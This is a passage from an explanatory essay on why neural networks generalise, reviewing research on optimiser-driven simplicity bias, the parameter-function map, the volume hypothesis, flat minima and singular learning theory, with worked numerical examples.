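- The loss is smooth, always falls as an example's score improves, and has an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does.
- The learning rate is fixed and below a limit that depends on the loss and the data.

Then, from any starting point, the weights after t steps are

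w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest vector w that satisfies w·x ≥ 1 for every example x, after we flip the signs of the inputs in the second class. Its direction gives the widest margin between the two classes. The remainder ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t, so the direction of w(t) converges to that of ŵ. A similar theorem covers cross-entropy with more than two classes, for almost all separable datasets.

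Because the loss has an exponential tail, an example with score z contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e⁻ᶻ. An example with a score of 5 therefore contributes about 150 times as much as one with a score of 10. If the weights double, the scores become 10 and 20, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. Eventually almost all of the gradient comes from the examples nearest the boundary, and each step moves the weights in the directions of those examples. The starting point stops mattering because the weights grow far larger than their initial values.

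Standard results in learning theory guarantee that linear classifiers with large margins generalise well, as the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out. For linear classifiers, then, there is a complete argument that the update rule leads to good performance on new data.

The direction converges slowly, though. After t steps, the loss has fallen in proportion to 1/t, but for almost all datasets the error in the direction has fallen only as 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of about a thousand but only halves the error in the direction.

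Soudry and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR10 with SGD and momentum. The table shows three stages of that run.

| Epoch | Norm of weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

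The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. The theory predicts this, because larger weights make the network more confident about the images it still gets wrong. Stopping training when the validation loss began to rise would have been too early. But nearly all the improvement in validation error came before epoch 400, when the network was still making a few training errors. The margin widened slowly after that, which can explain at most a fifth of a percentage point of the improvement.

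The theorem does not cover that network, because it extends exactly to a deep ReLU network only if a single layer is being trained and the ReLUs eventually stop switching on and off. Later work on networks with several trained layers suggests that gradient descent often moves toward the widest margin relative to the combined norm of all the weights. In a nonlinear network, many different weight settings can share that property, and researchers know what it implies about the function the network computes only in special cases.

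### Learning one component at a time

One of these special cases is the deep linear network, which has no ReLUs. A two-layer version computes W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. It can compute only what a single table could, but it trains differently because the two tables multiply each other.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved this training process in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They started from the table of correlations between inputs and outputs in the training data. The singular value decomposition, a standard operation, splits this table into components, each linking a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs with some strength s. In data about living things, a strong component might separate plants from animals and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

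Under suitable conditions each component trains independently, as its own copy of the two-weight network with s in place of the target 2. With very small steps, and with time measured in units that absorb the learning rate, its two weights follow

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Let u = ab be the part of the component learned so far. By the product rule, du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If the weights are balanced, meaning that a = b, then a² + b² = 2u and

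du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is the equation for a population that grows until it reaches a limit. Growth is slow when u is small, speeds up as u rises, and stops at u = s. The solution is

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

where u₀ is the starting value. The strength s appears in the exponent, so the time a component takes to learn is roughly proportional to 1/s.

Starting from u = 0.01, a component with s = 4 is 90% learned at t ≈ 1.0. A component with s = 1 is only 7% learned by then and reaches 90% at t ≈ 3.4. Between these times, the network computes roughly the best function that uses only the strong component. The number of components in use is the rank of W₂W₁, so training passes through solutions of rising rank. The loss falls in steps, with a plateau while the next component is still too small to reduce the loss noticeably.

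A single-layer network would not learn in these stages. Its equation would be du/dt = s − u, and it would learn 90% of each component by t ≈ 2.3. The second layer adds the factor 2u, which makes growth depend on what the network has already learned.

The exact solution requires uncorrelated, equally scaled inputs and starting weights already aligned with the components. Saxe and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a linear network from small random weights on 32 input patterns, each with 1,000 output features arranged in a hierarchy. Their formula approximated the learning curves well. It was also reasonably accurate for a network with tanh, an S-shaped nonlinear function, between its layers, but they warned that this accuracy probably depends on the task.

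A linear network with enough neurons eventually learns every component, so training can pass through simple solutions without ending at one. The order in which the network learns components affects the final solution if engineers stop training early, or if the data leave part of the function undetermined. Simon and colleagues mention the hypothesis that strong components tend to be signal and weak ones noise, so learning the strong ones first helps generalisation. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that when the data leave some of a table's entries undetermined, gradient descent on a product of two tables finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of its component strengths. Minimising this norm tends to favour low rank, but the conjecture applies only when both the starting weights and the steps are infinitesimally small.

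### Measurements on nonlinear networks

A network with ReLUs doesn't divide neatly into independent components, so researchers have measured what such networks compute at different stages of training. Lai and Jin (2025), in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, summarise two well-known experiments. Kalimeris and colleagues (2019) found that in the first phase of training with SGD, a linear classifier could account for most of what a highly nonlinear network had learned, and that the network learned more complex functions later. Rahaman and colleagues (2019) used Fourier analysis, which breaks a function into waves, and found that networks learned low-frequency waves, which change slowly as the input changes, before high-frequency ones. This tendency to learn low frequencies first is called spectral bias.

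The neural tangent kernel explains spectral bias for very wide networks in lazy training. The kernel has a set of basic patterns, called eigenfunctions, and the network's error along each one shrinks at a rate set by that pattern's eigenvalue. With a learning rate of 0.1, halving the error takes one step for a pattern with eigenvalue 5 and 138 steps for one with eigenvalue 0.05. According to *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), the kernels of commonly used architectures strongly favour simple functions. Spectral bias can be derived mathematically in this limit, but the evidence for it in ordinary networks is still empirical.

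A preference for simple features can also last until training ends. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this on data in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. After training, the researchers scrambled one kind of feature at a time and measured how well the networks still separated the classes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all still scored 1.00 when the complex features were scrambled, but only about 0.5 when the simple feature was. A plausible reason is that once the simple feature fits the labels, little error remains to drive learning of the others. Whether relying on the simple feature helps on new data depends on whether it still predicts the label there.

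Some theorems now cover small nonlinear networks. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves that the bias toward simple solutions exists in two-layer networks with small weights, without assuming any special structure in the data. The proof does not identify which features the network learns.

*SGD Learning on Neural Networks* gives a more specific notion of what is easy to learn. It considers functions of d inputs that depend on only a few of them, and defines the "leap" as, roughly, the largest number of new inputs that the network must learn at once. If every input is 1 or −1, the function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because each term adds only one new input. The single term x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3, because one or two of its inputs alone give no information about the output. The paper conjectures that training time grows roughly as d to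 the power of the leap, or as d² if the leap is less than 2. With 100 inputs, this gives about 10,000 for the first function and 1,000,000 for the second, although the second has the shorter formula. So far the conjecture has been proved only for a class of functions on Gaussian data, with two-layer networks and extra assumptions about how SGD runs.

### Plateaus in many architectures

Learning in stages also occurs in convolutional networks and in attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) offer a common explanation in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They call a function simple for a given architecture if it needs few units, which are neurons in a fully connected layer, kernels (small reusable filters) in a convolutional layer, and heads in an attention layer. A simple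 function has low rank in a linear network and few kinks in a ReLU network.

Their first theorem concerns points where the gradient is zero. Suppose a network with one neuron has reached its best possible weights, and the neuron's output weight is 6. A network with two copies of that neuron, with output weights of 2 and 4, computes the same function, and its gradient is also zero. But this point is usually a saddle, because making the two neurons different can reduce the loss. A wide network's loss landscape therefore usually contains a saddle for the best solution of every narrower network.

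Another theorem explains how the search could move between these saddles. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so under very small steps they stay identical. A network with a hundred identical neurons therefore behaves like a network with one. If training starts close to such an arrangement, the network can approach the best one-neuron solution, slow down near that saddle, and then leave along a path where it behaves as though it had two neurons. This is called saddle-to-saddle training.

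The search stays close to these paths for different reasons in different architectures. In linear networks, the cause is the difference in strength between components. In linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention, the cause is random differences in the starting weights. Small weights there grow roughly as dv/dt = v², so a head that starts slightly ahead increases its lead. If two weights start at 0.01 and 0.005, the second has reached only 0.0099 when the first reaches 1, so the ratio between them has grown from 2 to about 100.

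Zhang, Saxe and Latham tested predictions based on this difference in simulations on tasks with three components. Adding heads shortened the plateaus in linear attention, because with more random starting values the largest ones are closer together. Adding neurons to a linear network had little effect. Giving all the components equal strength removed every plateau except the first in the linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in linear attention.

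The two theorems apply to deep networks of all these types, but the analysis of the training path covers only two-layer networks and relies partly on heuristic arguments. Tanh networks start out with low rank when their initial weights are small, but they probably do not go from saddle to saddle in general, because low rank does not make them behave like narrower networks.

### Starting weights, depth and noise

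The strength of the bias depends on choices that engineers make for other reasons, most clearly the size of the starting weights. The equation du/dt = 2u(s − u) gives the following results for components of strength s = 4 and s = 1.

| Starting value of u | Strong component 90% learned at | Weak component learned by then | Weak component 90% learned at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | t = 1.60 | 0.2% | t = 5.70 |
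| 0.01 | t = 1.02 | 7% | t = 3.40 |
| 0.5 | t = 0.52 | 74% | t = 1.10 |

Networks that start with small weights train slowly, in distinct stages. Larger starting weights speed up training and blur the stages together. Zhang, Saxe and Latham saw this change happen gradually in their simulations. At intermediate sizes the plateaus were faint, but the networks still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity. With large random weights the stages generally disappear. They also found that linear networks with large starting weights of low rank learned in stages, so starting near zero is not strictly necessary for stages to occur.

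Depth strengthens the bias. In a chain of three equal weights, u = a³ and the equation becomes du/dt = 3u^(4/3)(s − u). Starting again from u = 0.01, the weak component is only about 2% learned when the strong one reaches 90%, compared with 7% for two layers. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) proved a related result for deep ReLU networks with small starting weights: in the best direction for leaving the saddle at zero, the strongest component of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other. The guaranteed factor is only 2 at layer 16, and the result applies only to the first stage of training.

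The effect of noise depends on its source. Simon and colleagues list stronger mini-batch noise, the sampling noise of SGD, among the factors shown to strengthen the bias towards low rank. In *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, Chang and Khanna (2025) suggest why this noise might favour shared features. They analyse small movements around a solution and measure its coherence, the degree to which the loss curves in the same directions for different training examples. Coherence is high when a network uses common features for many examples and low when it memorises each example with a separate neuron. They prove that the learning rate at which SGD is sure to leave a solution rises with coherence, so the memorising solution becomes unstable first as the learning rate increases.

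Adding random noise to the weights before computing each gradient did not change the stability threshold, and only made the search leave unstable solutions faster. SAM, a variant of SGD that computes each gradient a short distance uphill, has a stricter threshold and so should favour shared features more strongly. These results rest on a quadratic approximation near the solution, and their clearest illustration is a two-layer ReLU network on artificial data.

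There is also evidence that mini-batch noise is unnecessary. Lai and Jin describe an experiment by Geiping and colleagues, who trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, with full-batch gradients on CIFAR-10. With explicit penalties in place of the noise, the network reached 95.67% accuracy, about the same as a well-tuned SGD baseline.

### When the optimiser changes the solution

Changing the update rule can change the solution even with the same starting point and data. On the equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, the gradient for w₂ is always twice the gradient for w₁. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by that weight's typical gradient size, so the factor of 2 cancels and both weights move by the same amount, apart from a very slight difference caused by a tiny constant in Adam's formula. From zero, Adam moves toward (1.67, 1.67) instead of gradient descent's solution, (1, 2), and for the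 new input (1, 0) it predicts 1.67 instead of 1.

Soudry and colleagues found a similar difference in classification. They multiplied one of the two input coordinates by 20 and trained a linear classifier for two million epochs. Gradient descent approached the direction of the widest margin, with or without momentum. Adam also classified every training example correctly, but ended in a different direction.

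The sharpest contrast so far is with Muon. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies Muon and an idealised form of it, Spectral GD. At each step, Spectral GD splits the gradient for a whole table of weights into components and sets the size of every nonzero component to 1. Muon does this approximately and adds momentum.

In the two-layer linear network, this removes the factors that made strong components grow faster. The weights a and b of every component now grow at rate 1 until ab reaches s, so from a start near zero, ab = t². The component with s = 1 is fully learned at t = 1. The one with s = 4 is a quarter learned by then and finishes at t = 2. Because all the components grow at the same speed, the network never passes through a low-rank solution. It also avoids the saddles, which partly explains its speed. Dragutinović and colleagues credit the result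 for linear networks to earlier work by Vasudeva and colleagues, and prove a similar one for linear attention, where gradient descent trains the heads one at a time and Spectral GD trains them all together.

Their experiments tested the effects of losing this order. In one, a linear network received numbers from 1 to 4 in seven input codes and had to produce the matching vector through one of seven output channels. Each code and channel had its own layer, but all of them shared a middle layer of 64 by 64 weights. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs of code and channel, and both SGD and Spectral GD fitted these perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right answers on the 35 pairs left out of training, and its middle layer had a rank of about 4, which is the rank the task requires. The Spectral GD network did badly on those 35 pairs and had a much higher effective rank, which suggests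 that it had memorised each training pair separately.

Another experiment trained small transformers, with two layers and two heads in each, using either SGD or the full Muon optimiser. The transformers learned to continue sequences that go round the numbers 1 to 8 with a fixed skip, such as 1, 4, 7, 2 for a skip of 3. The training skips were 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. On the missing skip of −2, the SGD transformer did almost as well as on the skip of 2, but the Muon transformer did poorly. Making the weights learn in a planned order helped Muon, but presenting the data in a planned order did not.

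Losing the bias sometimes helps. The researchers also trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits, with one extra pixel in each image whose position indicated the label. When the pixel was faint, the SGD network relied mainly on the digit and did better than the Muon network on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright, it became the dominant feature and the Muon network did better. Other studies they cite found Muon better at learning rare classes and rarely mentioned facts, where giving weak components equal weight is an advantage.

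All these tasks are small, and the first two have a shared structure that favours low-rank solutions. Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test Muon at larger scale. A direct comparison would be difficult, because nobody yet knows how to train large language models stably with plain SGD. Developers use Adam or Muon instead, so the exact results about gradient descent probably do not describe the path that the largest models follow.

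The training path is also unlikely to be the only source of simplicity. Lai and Jin cite experiments in which networks trained without gradients generalised about as well as those trained with SGD.

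## How the network's structure favours simple functions

If networks trained without gradients can generalise about as well as those trained with SGD, the path of the search may matter less than it seems. A rival explanation for generalisation is that most settings of the weights compute simple functions. A search that did not itself favour simple functions would then still usually end at one, because they take up most of the weight space.

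### Drawing weights at random

A single neuron shows the effect. Suppose it takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. With four possible input pairs there are 16 possible functions, and the neuron can compute 14 of them. If we draw w₁, w₂ and b at random between −1 and 1, we get "always 0" 27% of the time and "always 1" another 27%. We get the function that copies x₁ 4% of the time, and "both inputs are 1" only 2%. This last function is rare because w₁ + w₂ has to outweigh a negative b when neither weight can do so alone.

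In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) looked for the same unevenness in a network with seven inputs of 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. The researchers sampled up to 10¹⁰ random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared.

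Some functions appeared many times, whereas practically none would have appeared twice if all were equally likely. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7r), or about 1.1% for the most common one. If this rule also holds for functions too rare to appear in any sample, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. The results were similar whether the weights came from a Gaussian or a uniform distribution.

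To measure complexity, they wrote a function's 128 outputs as a string and calculated its Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is roughly the number of new patterns found when reading the string from start to end. A string of alternating 0s and 1s scores low, while a string of coin tosses scores high. All the common functions scored low. More common functions also tended to have shorter minimal logical formulas, so the result does not depend on using Lempel-Ziv complexity.

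A bound from algorithmic information theory explains why common functions have to be simple:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that random weights compute f, K(f) approximates the length of the shortest program that produces f, and a and b are constants for the network. If the network's design is simple to describe, any common function must also have a short description. For example, a function that comes up once in a thousand draws of the weights must be among the thousand most common, so one can specify it by describing the network and giving the function's rank, which takes only ten bits.

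Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not prove that any function is common. A network that spread its weight settings evenly over all functions would also satisfy it. The evidence that real networks are biased therefore comes from the sampling. They found a similar relation, using a different measure of complexity, in a four-layer convolutional network that labelled 1,000 CIFAR10 images.

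### From random networks to trained ones

Random weights almost never fit a training set, but we can draw many settings and keep only those that do. Suppose the neuron's training data require it to output 0 for the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Only "always 0" and "both inputs are 1" fit. They take up 13/48 and 1/48 of the weight space, so among the draws we keep, "always 0" turns up 13 times out of 14. In general, for a function f that fits the data,

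P(f | data) = P(f) / P(data)

where P(data) is the probability that random weights fit the whole training set. This is the Bayesian posterior, and it passes on whatever bias the untrained network had. The bias helps only if the true function is one of the favoured ones. If the right answer for (1, 1) is 1, our neuron will be wrong there 13 times out of 14.

The size of P(data) also gives a guarantee about new data. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a theorem from the PAC-Bayes family, which with probability 1 − δ gives

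−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(data)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

for m training examples and an average error ε on new ones. If random networks fitted the labels no more often than coin tosses would, P(data) would be 2⁻ᵐ and the theorem would only promise an error of slightly more than 50%. For a convolutional network and 10,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, sorted into two groups, the bound was 13.4% and the actual error 2.3%. A bound of 13.4% corresponds to a P(data) of roughly 10⁻⁶²⁰. That is absurdly small, but coin tosses would manage only 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. On CIFAR10 the bound was 48.5% and the error 32.0%. The bounds are loose, but they rose along with the true error as the researchers randomised more of the labels.

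Strictly, the theorem applies to random draws that happen to fit. To apply it to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that SGD picks almost uniformly from the settings that fit. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this assumption. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks on the same data, recorded how each one labelled a set of test examples, and counted how often each labelling occurred. They then estimated how often random sampling would produce the same labelling.

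The two probabilities agreed closely for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on images and on film reviews, and with Adam as well as SGD. Under random sampling, the probabilities of different labellings varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD found the tiny fraction with the highest probabilities. The researchers concluded that the parameter-function map is the main reason networks generalise, and they treat the effects of the optimiser, batch size and learning rate as second-order.

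This agreement is impressive but not conclusive. Drawing random weights until they fit a training set of that size is infeasible, so Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact only for infinitely wide networks. The agreement also doesn't show that random sampling explains SGD's solutions, because the two would find many of the same functions if the training path independently favoured simple ones, as discussed in the last section.

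In a later experiment, described in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the bias by moving networks from an ordered regime towards a chaotic one, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. In the ordered regime, the bias almost exactly cancels the growth in the number of functions. There are about 2ᴷ functions that take K bits to describe, so if each has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, every level of complexity gets the same total probability and the choice between levels depends on the data. With a bias half as strong, functions of 100 bits would together outweigh functions of 10 bits by a factor of 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, summarise the result as showing that moving towards chaos weakens the bias and harms generalisation.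 A strong bias therefore depends on how the network is set up, not just on its having layers of neurons.

### Guess and check

In 2022, Chiang and colleagues stated the idea in a testable form. Their volume hypothesis is that, among the weight settings with low training loss, those that generalise well take up far more space than those that do not. If so, even a crude search should usually find weights that generalise well. They tested this with "guess and check", which draws random weights until a set fits the training data. They compared the resulting networks with SGD-trained networks that had reached a similar loss, after adjusting for the size of the weights. Both did about equally well on test images, and the team concluded that SGD's own bias was secondary.

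Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in this comparison. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from unusually large weights, between −1 and 1. Large weights give large outputs, so the loss falls to almost nothing as soon as the network gets every training image right. The gradient then nearly vanishes, and the search stops with training images still close to the decision boundary. Guess and check avoids this problem because rescaling a ReLU layer changes the size of the outputs but not which class scores higher.

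Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks to tell 0s from 7s using 16 MNIST images. With the large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess and check averaged 82.8%, much as Chiang and colleagues had reported. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess and check stayed the same. When they used SGD to train networks found by guess and check further, test accuracy improved in almost every case, even though the networks already fitted the training data perfectly. So for this task, SGD finds the best solutions even though they occupy only a small part of the space of solutions.

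Peleg and Hein found that widening the networks improved SGD but made little difference to guess and check, or to the chance that a random network would fit the data. The benefit of width must therefore come from the search. Chiang and colleagues had found that guess and check does improve with width, but Peleg and Hein traced this to the adjustment for weight size, which is not comparable between networks of different widths. Adding layers made guess and check worse, and SGD either got worse too or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

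These experiments needed tiny training sets. Random labels would match 32 two-class examples only once in about four billion attempts. Random networks often succeed sooner, but the number of attempts they need still grows exponentially with the number of examples. Peleg and Hein stopped at 32 images for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR10.

Physicists have methods for estimating how many arrangements of a system have a given energy without drawing arrangements blindly. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) applied one such method to a small network that classified points on a spiral. At zero training error, the solutions with the largest volume had very high test accuracy. Yang and colleagues (2026) used simulation techniques from molecular dynamics on a wider range of tasks with more data. According to Pakman and colleagues, Yang's team found that in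 many cases most of the low-loss volume generalises as well as carefully tuned SGD, or better. In one of their examples, this advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

The large-volume solutions may have other merits. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) reports an experiment on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. After memorising new, noisy data, networks sampled by volume kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, fell to about 75%.

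### Counting networks by test accuracy

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained why Peleg and Hein's results differed from those of Yang and colleagues, so they studied training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes. They simplified the problem by allowing each weight to be only +1 or −1. Their smallest network has 75,958 weights, so it has 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings. They wanted to estimate how many of those settings fit the whole training set and also reach a given test accuracy.

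They used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which moves from one network to another by flipping a few weights at a time, here usually three to nine. It keeps a running estimate g of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy, and accepts a proposed move with probability

min(1, g(current) / g(proposed))

so the walk readily moves to rare kinds of network and is reluctant to move to common ones. At every step, the algorithm multiplies the estimate for the current combination by a factor f, initially 2.718. Once the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly in the right proportions. The algorithm then replaces f by its square root and continues with finer corrections until f is almost 1. The longest of these runs took 645 hours.

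The table compares two test accuracies on MNIST, where guessing would score 10%. The first is the most common accuracy among networks that fit the training data, and a network sampled at random from these would almost certainly score close to it. The second is the average accuracy of networks trained on the full batch by a gradient method adapted to binary weights.

| Network | 30 examples: random / gradient | 300 examples: random / gradient | 600 examples: random / gradient |
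|---|---|---|---|
| Base (75,958 weights) | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| Deeper (76,282 weights) | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| Wider (151,862 weights) | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |

For the base network, the gap falls from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture's bias matters more as data accumulate. In the deeper network, the gap falls to 8.3 points at 300 examples and then rises to 12.6, although that network's accuracy also varied by several points between runs.

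The conclusion depends partly on how we measure the gap. The random base network makes 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 training examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the ratio instead falls from 1.7 to 1.4. The data suggest that the gap narrows with more examples, but they do not show that random sampling would match training on a training set of realistic size. We also do not know whether networks with continuous weights, or with billions of weights, behave the same way.

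Pakman and colleagues also think that the volume hypothesis itself needs explaining. Whether a solution generalises depends on the data it is tested on, so the network alone can't explain why solutions that generalise take up a lot of space. They regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. Simple functions take up a lot of space, and they generalise when the data are simple in the same way.

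### What theorists have proved about width and depth

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that guess and check fails in a simple setting, where networks reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the table's entries. The true table has low rank, and the network represents its guess as a product of tables of weights, like the linear networks of the last section.

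When the layers are very wide, each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms, and the entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve. Fitting the measured part of the table then gives no information about the rest. Alexander and colleagues proved that as the width grows, guess and check becomes no better than drawing one random setting and ignoring the data. Others had already proved that gradient descent from small starting weights reconstructs the table well in a two-layer linear version of the problem. Together, these results show that some networks do need gradient descent.

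Depth has the opposite effect. In a product of many random tables, the strongest component tends to outgrow the others. If each layer multiplied its lead over the next strongest by 1.5, ten layers would multiply that lead by about 58. Most random deep networks therefore compute something close to a table of rank one. When the true table also has rank one, the probability that guess and check generalises badly falls in proportion to 1/depth. This theorem requires linear layers, normalised weights and a true table of exactly rank one, so it is narrower than the theorem about width, which also covers tanh but not ReLU.

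In October 2026, Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result for ReLU networks with continuous weights. Take a network of width W and depth D, and suppose that a smaller one, of width w and depth d, would explain the data. If we pick uniformly among all bounded settings of the large network that fit n examples, its error on new data is, with high probability, at most of order

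wdWD / n

apart from logarithmic factors. With w = 5, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 150,000, although the network has about ten million weights.

The proof relies on the fact that the large network can reproduce the small one in a huge number of ways. A surplus neuron that always outputs zero, for example, can have any outgoing weights without affecting the function. The settings that reproduce the small network therefore take up much more space than those that memorise the data and do badly elsewhere. The researchers extended the argument to data with some corrupted labels. The guarantee still weakens in proportion to W, which fits the finding of Alexander and colleagues that guess and check does worse with wider networks. It also applies only if a small network can explain the data.

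### Flat and sharp minima

An older version of the argument concerns how the loss changes around a single solution. A minimum is flat if the weights can move some way from it without raising the loss much, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. Since the 1990s many researchers have believed that flat minima generalise better. One reason is that the weights at a flat minimum can be rounded with little effect on the loss, so they can be written with fewer digits, and solutions with short descriptions tend to generalise. Flat minima also have far more volume than sharp ones in high dimensions. A minimum that is twice as wide in each of 1,000 directions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the volume, or about 10³⁰¹.

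A good deal of evidence supports this. For instance, *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima* (2020) reports that a measure of the width of a minimum predicts generalisation well in both shallow and deep networks. The main difficulty is that the same function can have both flat and sharp minima. In the two-weight network, (1.46, 1.37) and (4, 0.5) both compute 2x, but the first has a sharpness of 4.01 and the second 16.25. The same rescaling of weights in a ReLU network can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing any prediction.

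Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found a counterexample that needs no artificial rescaling. They trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST, then measured the volume around each solution using only the loss on the smallest dataset. All the networks fitted that dataset, but the volumes around those trained on more data were much smaller, and these networks did far better on test images. Solutions that generalize well therefore exist even when data are scarce, but they are so sharp that training on the small dataset never finds them.

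They argue that more data helps because new examples shrink almost every minimum but shrink the poor ones faster, so good minima that were once relatively small become relatively large. When they added wrongly labelled images to the training set instead, they got solutions that fitted the original data but generalised badly and usually had smaller volumes than normal ones. Flatness is therefore a fair guide when comparing good solutions with those corrupted by bad labels, but it is misleading when comparing networks trained on different amounts of data. In modular arithmetic, however, training sometimes found solutions that had smaller volumes than the alternatives.

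Rescaling can produce infinite volumes, so Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, instead estimated the probability that random starting weights would land near a trained network and behave almost identically to it. For Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million weights, they estimated one in 10 to the power of 360 million. They found that this probability falls as a language model trains and is lower for networks that overfit.

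### Trading loss against volume

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how volume and loss compete. Let V(c) be the volume of the region around a solution in which the loss is within c of its minimum. As c gets small, the volume shrinks according to

V(c) ∝ c^λ

and the exponent λ, the learning coefficient, measures how degenerate the solution is. With two weights and a loss that curves in both directions, the region is an ellipse whose area is proportional to c, so λ = 1. In the a·b·x network, where the loss is flat along the hyperbola, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √c, so λ = ½. A lower λ means that more of the volume survives as one demands a lower loss.

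A Bayesian who sees n examples weights every setting by e^(−nL), where L is the average loss per example. Around a solution with loss L₀, most of the weight comes from settings within about 1/n of L₀, and their volume is proportional to n^(−λ). The total is therefore about e^(−nL₀) n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy

F ≈ nL₀ + λ log n

and the solution with the lower F is more probable. The formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly than log n.

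Suppose solution B has a loss 0.001 lower than solution A, but its λ is higher by 10. B is more probable only if 0.001n is greater than 10 log n, which happens above about 117,000 examples. With 10,000 examples, B's lower loss adds 10 to its log probability relative to A, and its smaller volume subtracts 92, so A is more probable by a factor of e⁸², or more than 10³⁵. With a million examples, the lower loss adds 1,000 and the smaller volume subtracts 138, so B is more probable. A simple solution can therefore dominate until there are enough data for a more intricate solution's lower loss to outweigh its smaller volume, which is close to what Fan and colleagues observed when they enlarged their datasets.

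None of this has to hold for gradient descent. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) sets out a condition under which SGD would sample from the Bayesian posterior: its noise would have to be equally strong in every direction, the same everywhere in weight space, and of the right overall strength. SGD's noise generally does not meet this condition. Even with suitable noise, a search would need an unrealistic amount of time to visit different solutions in proportion to their volumes. The two-weight network with tiny steps is an extreme case, because a² − b² never changes and so the search cannot explore the hyperbola.

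Scherlis and Belrose think the strict Bayesian version of the volume hypothesis is probably false for real networks. They favour a weaker version, in which volume determines which low-loss region the search reaches but not where it settles inside that region. On this view, the architecture makes simple functions plentiful, and the optimiser only has to choose among low-loss regions reasonably fairly. Peleg and Hein's results suggest that, at least with little training data, it does not choose fairly, and that this bias is an advantage.

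### Counting the goals an AI might have

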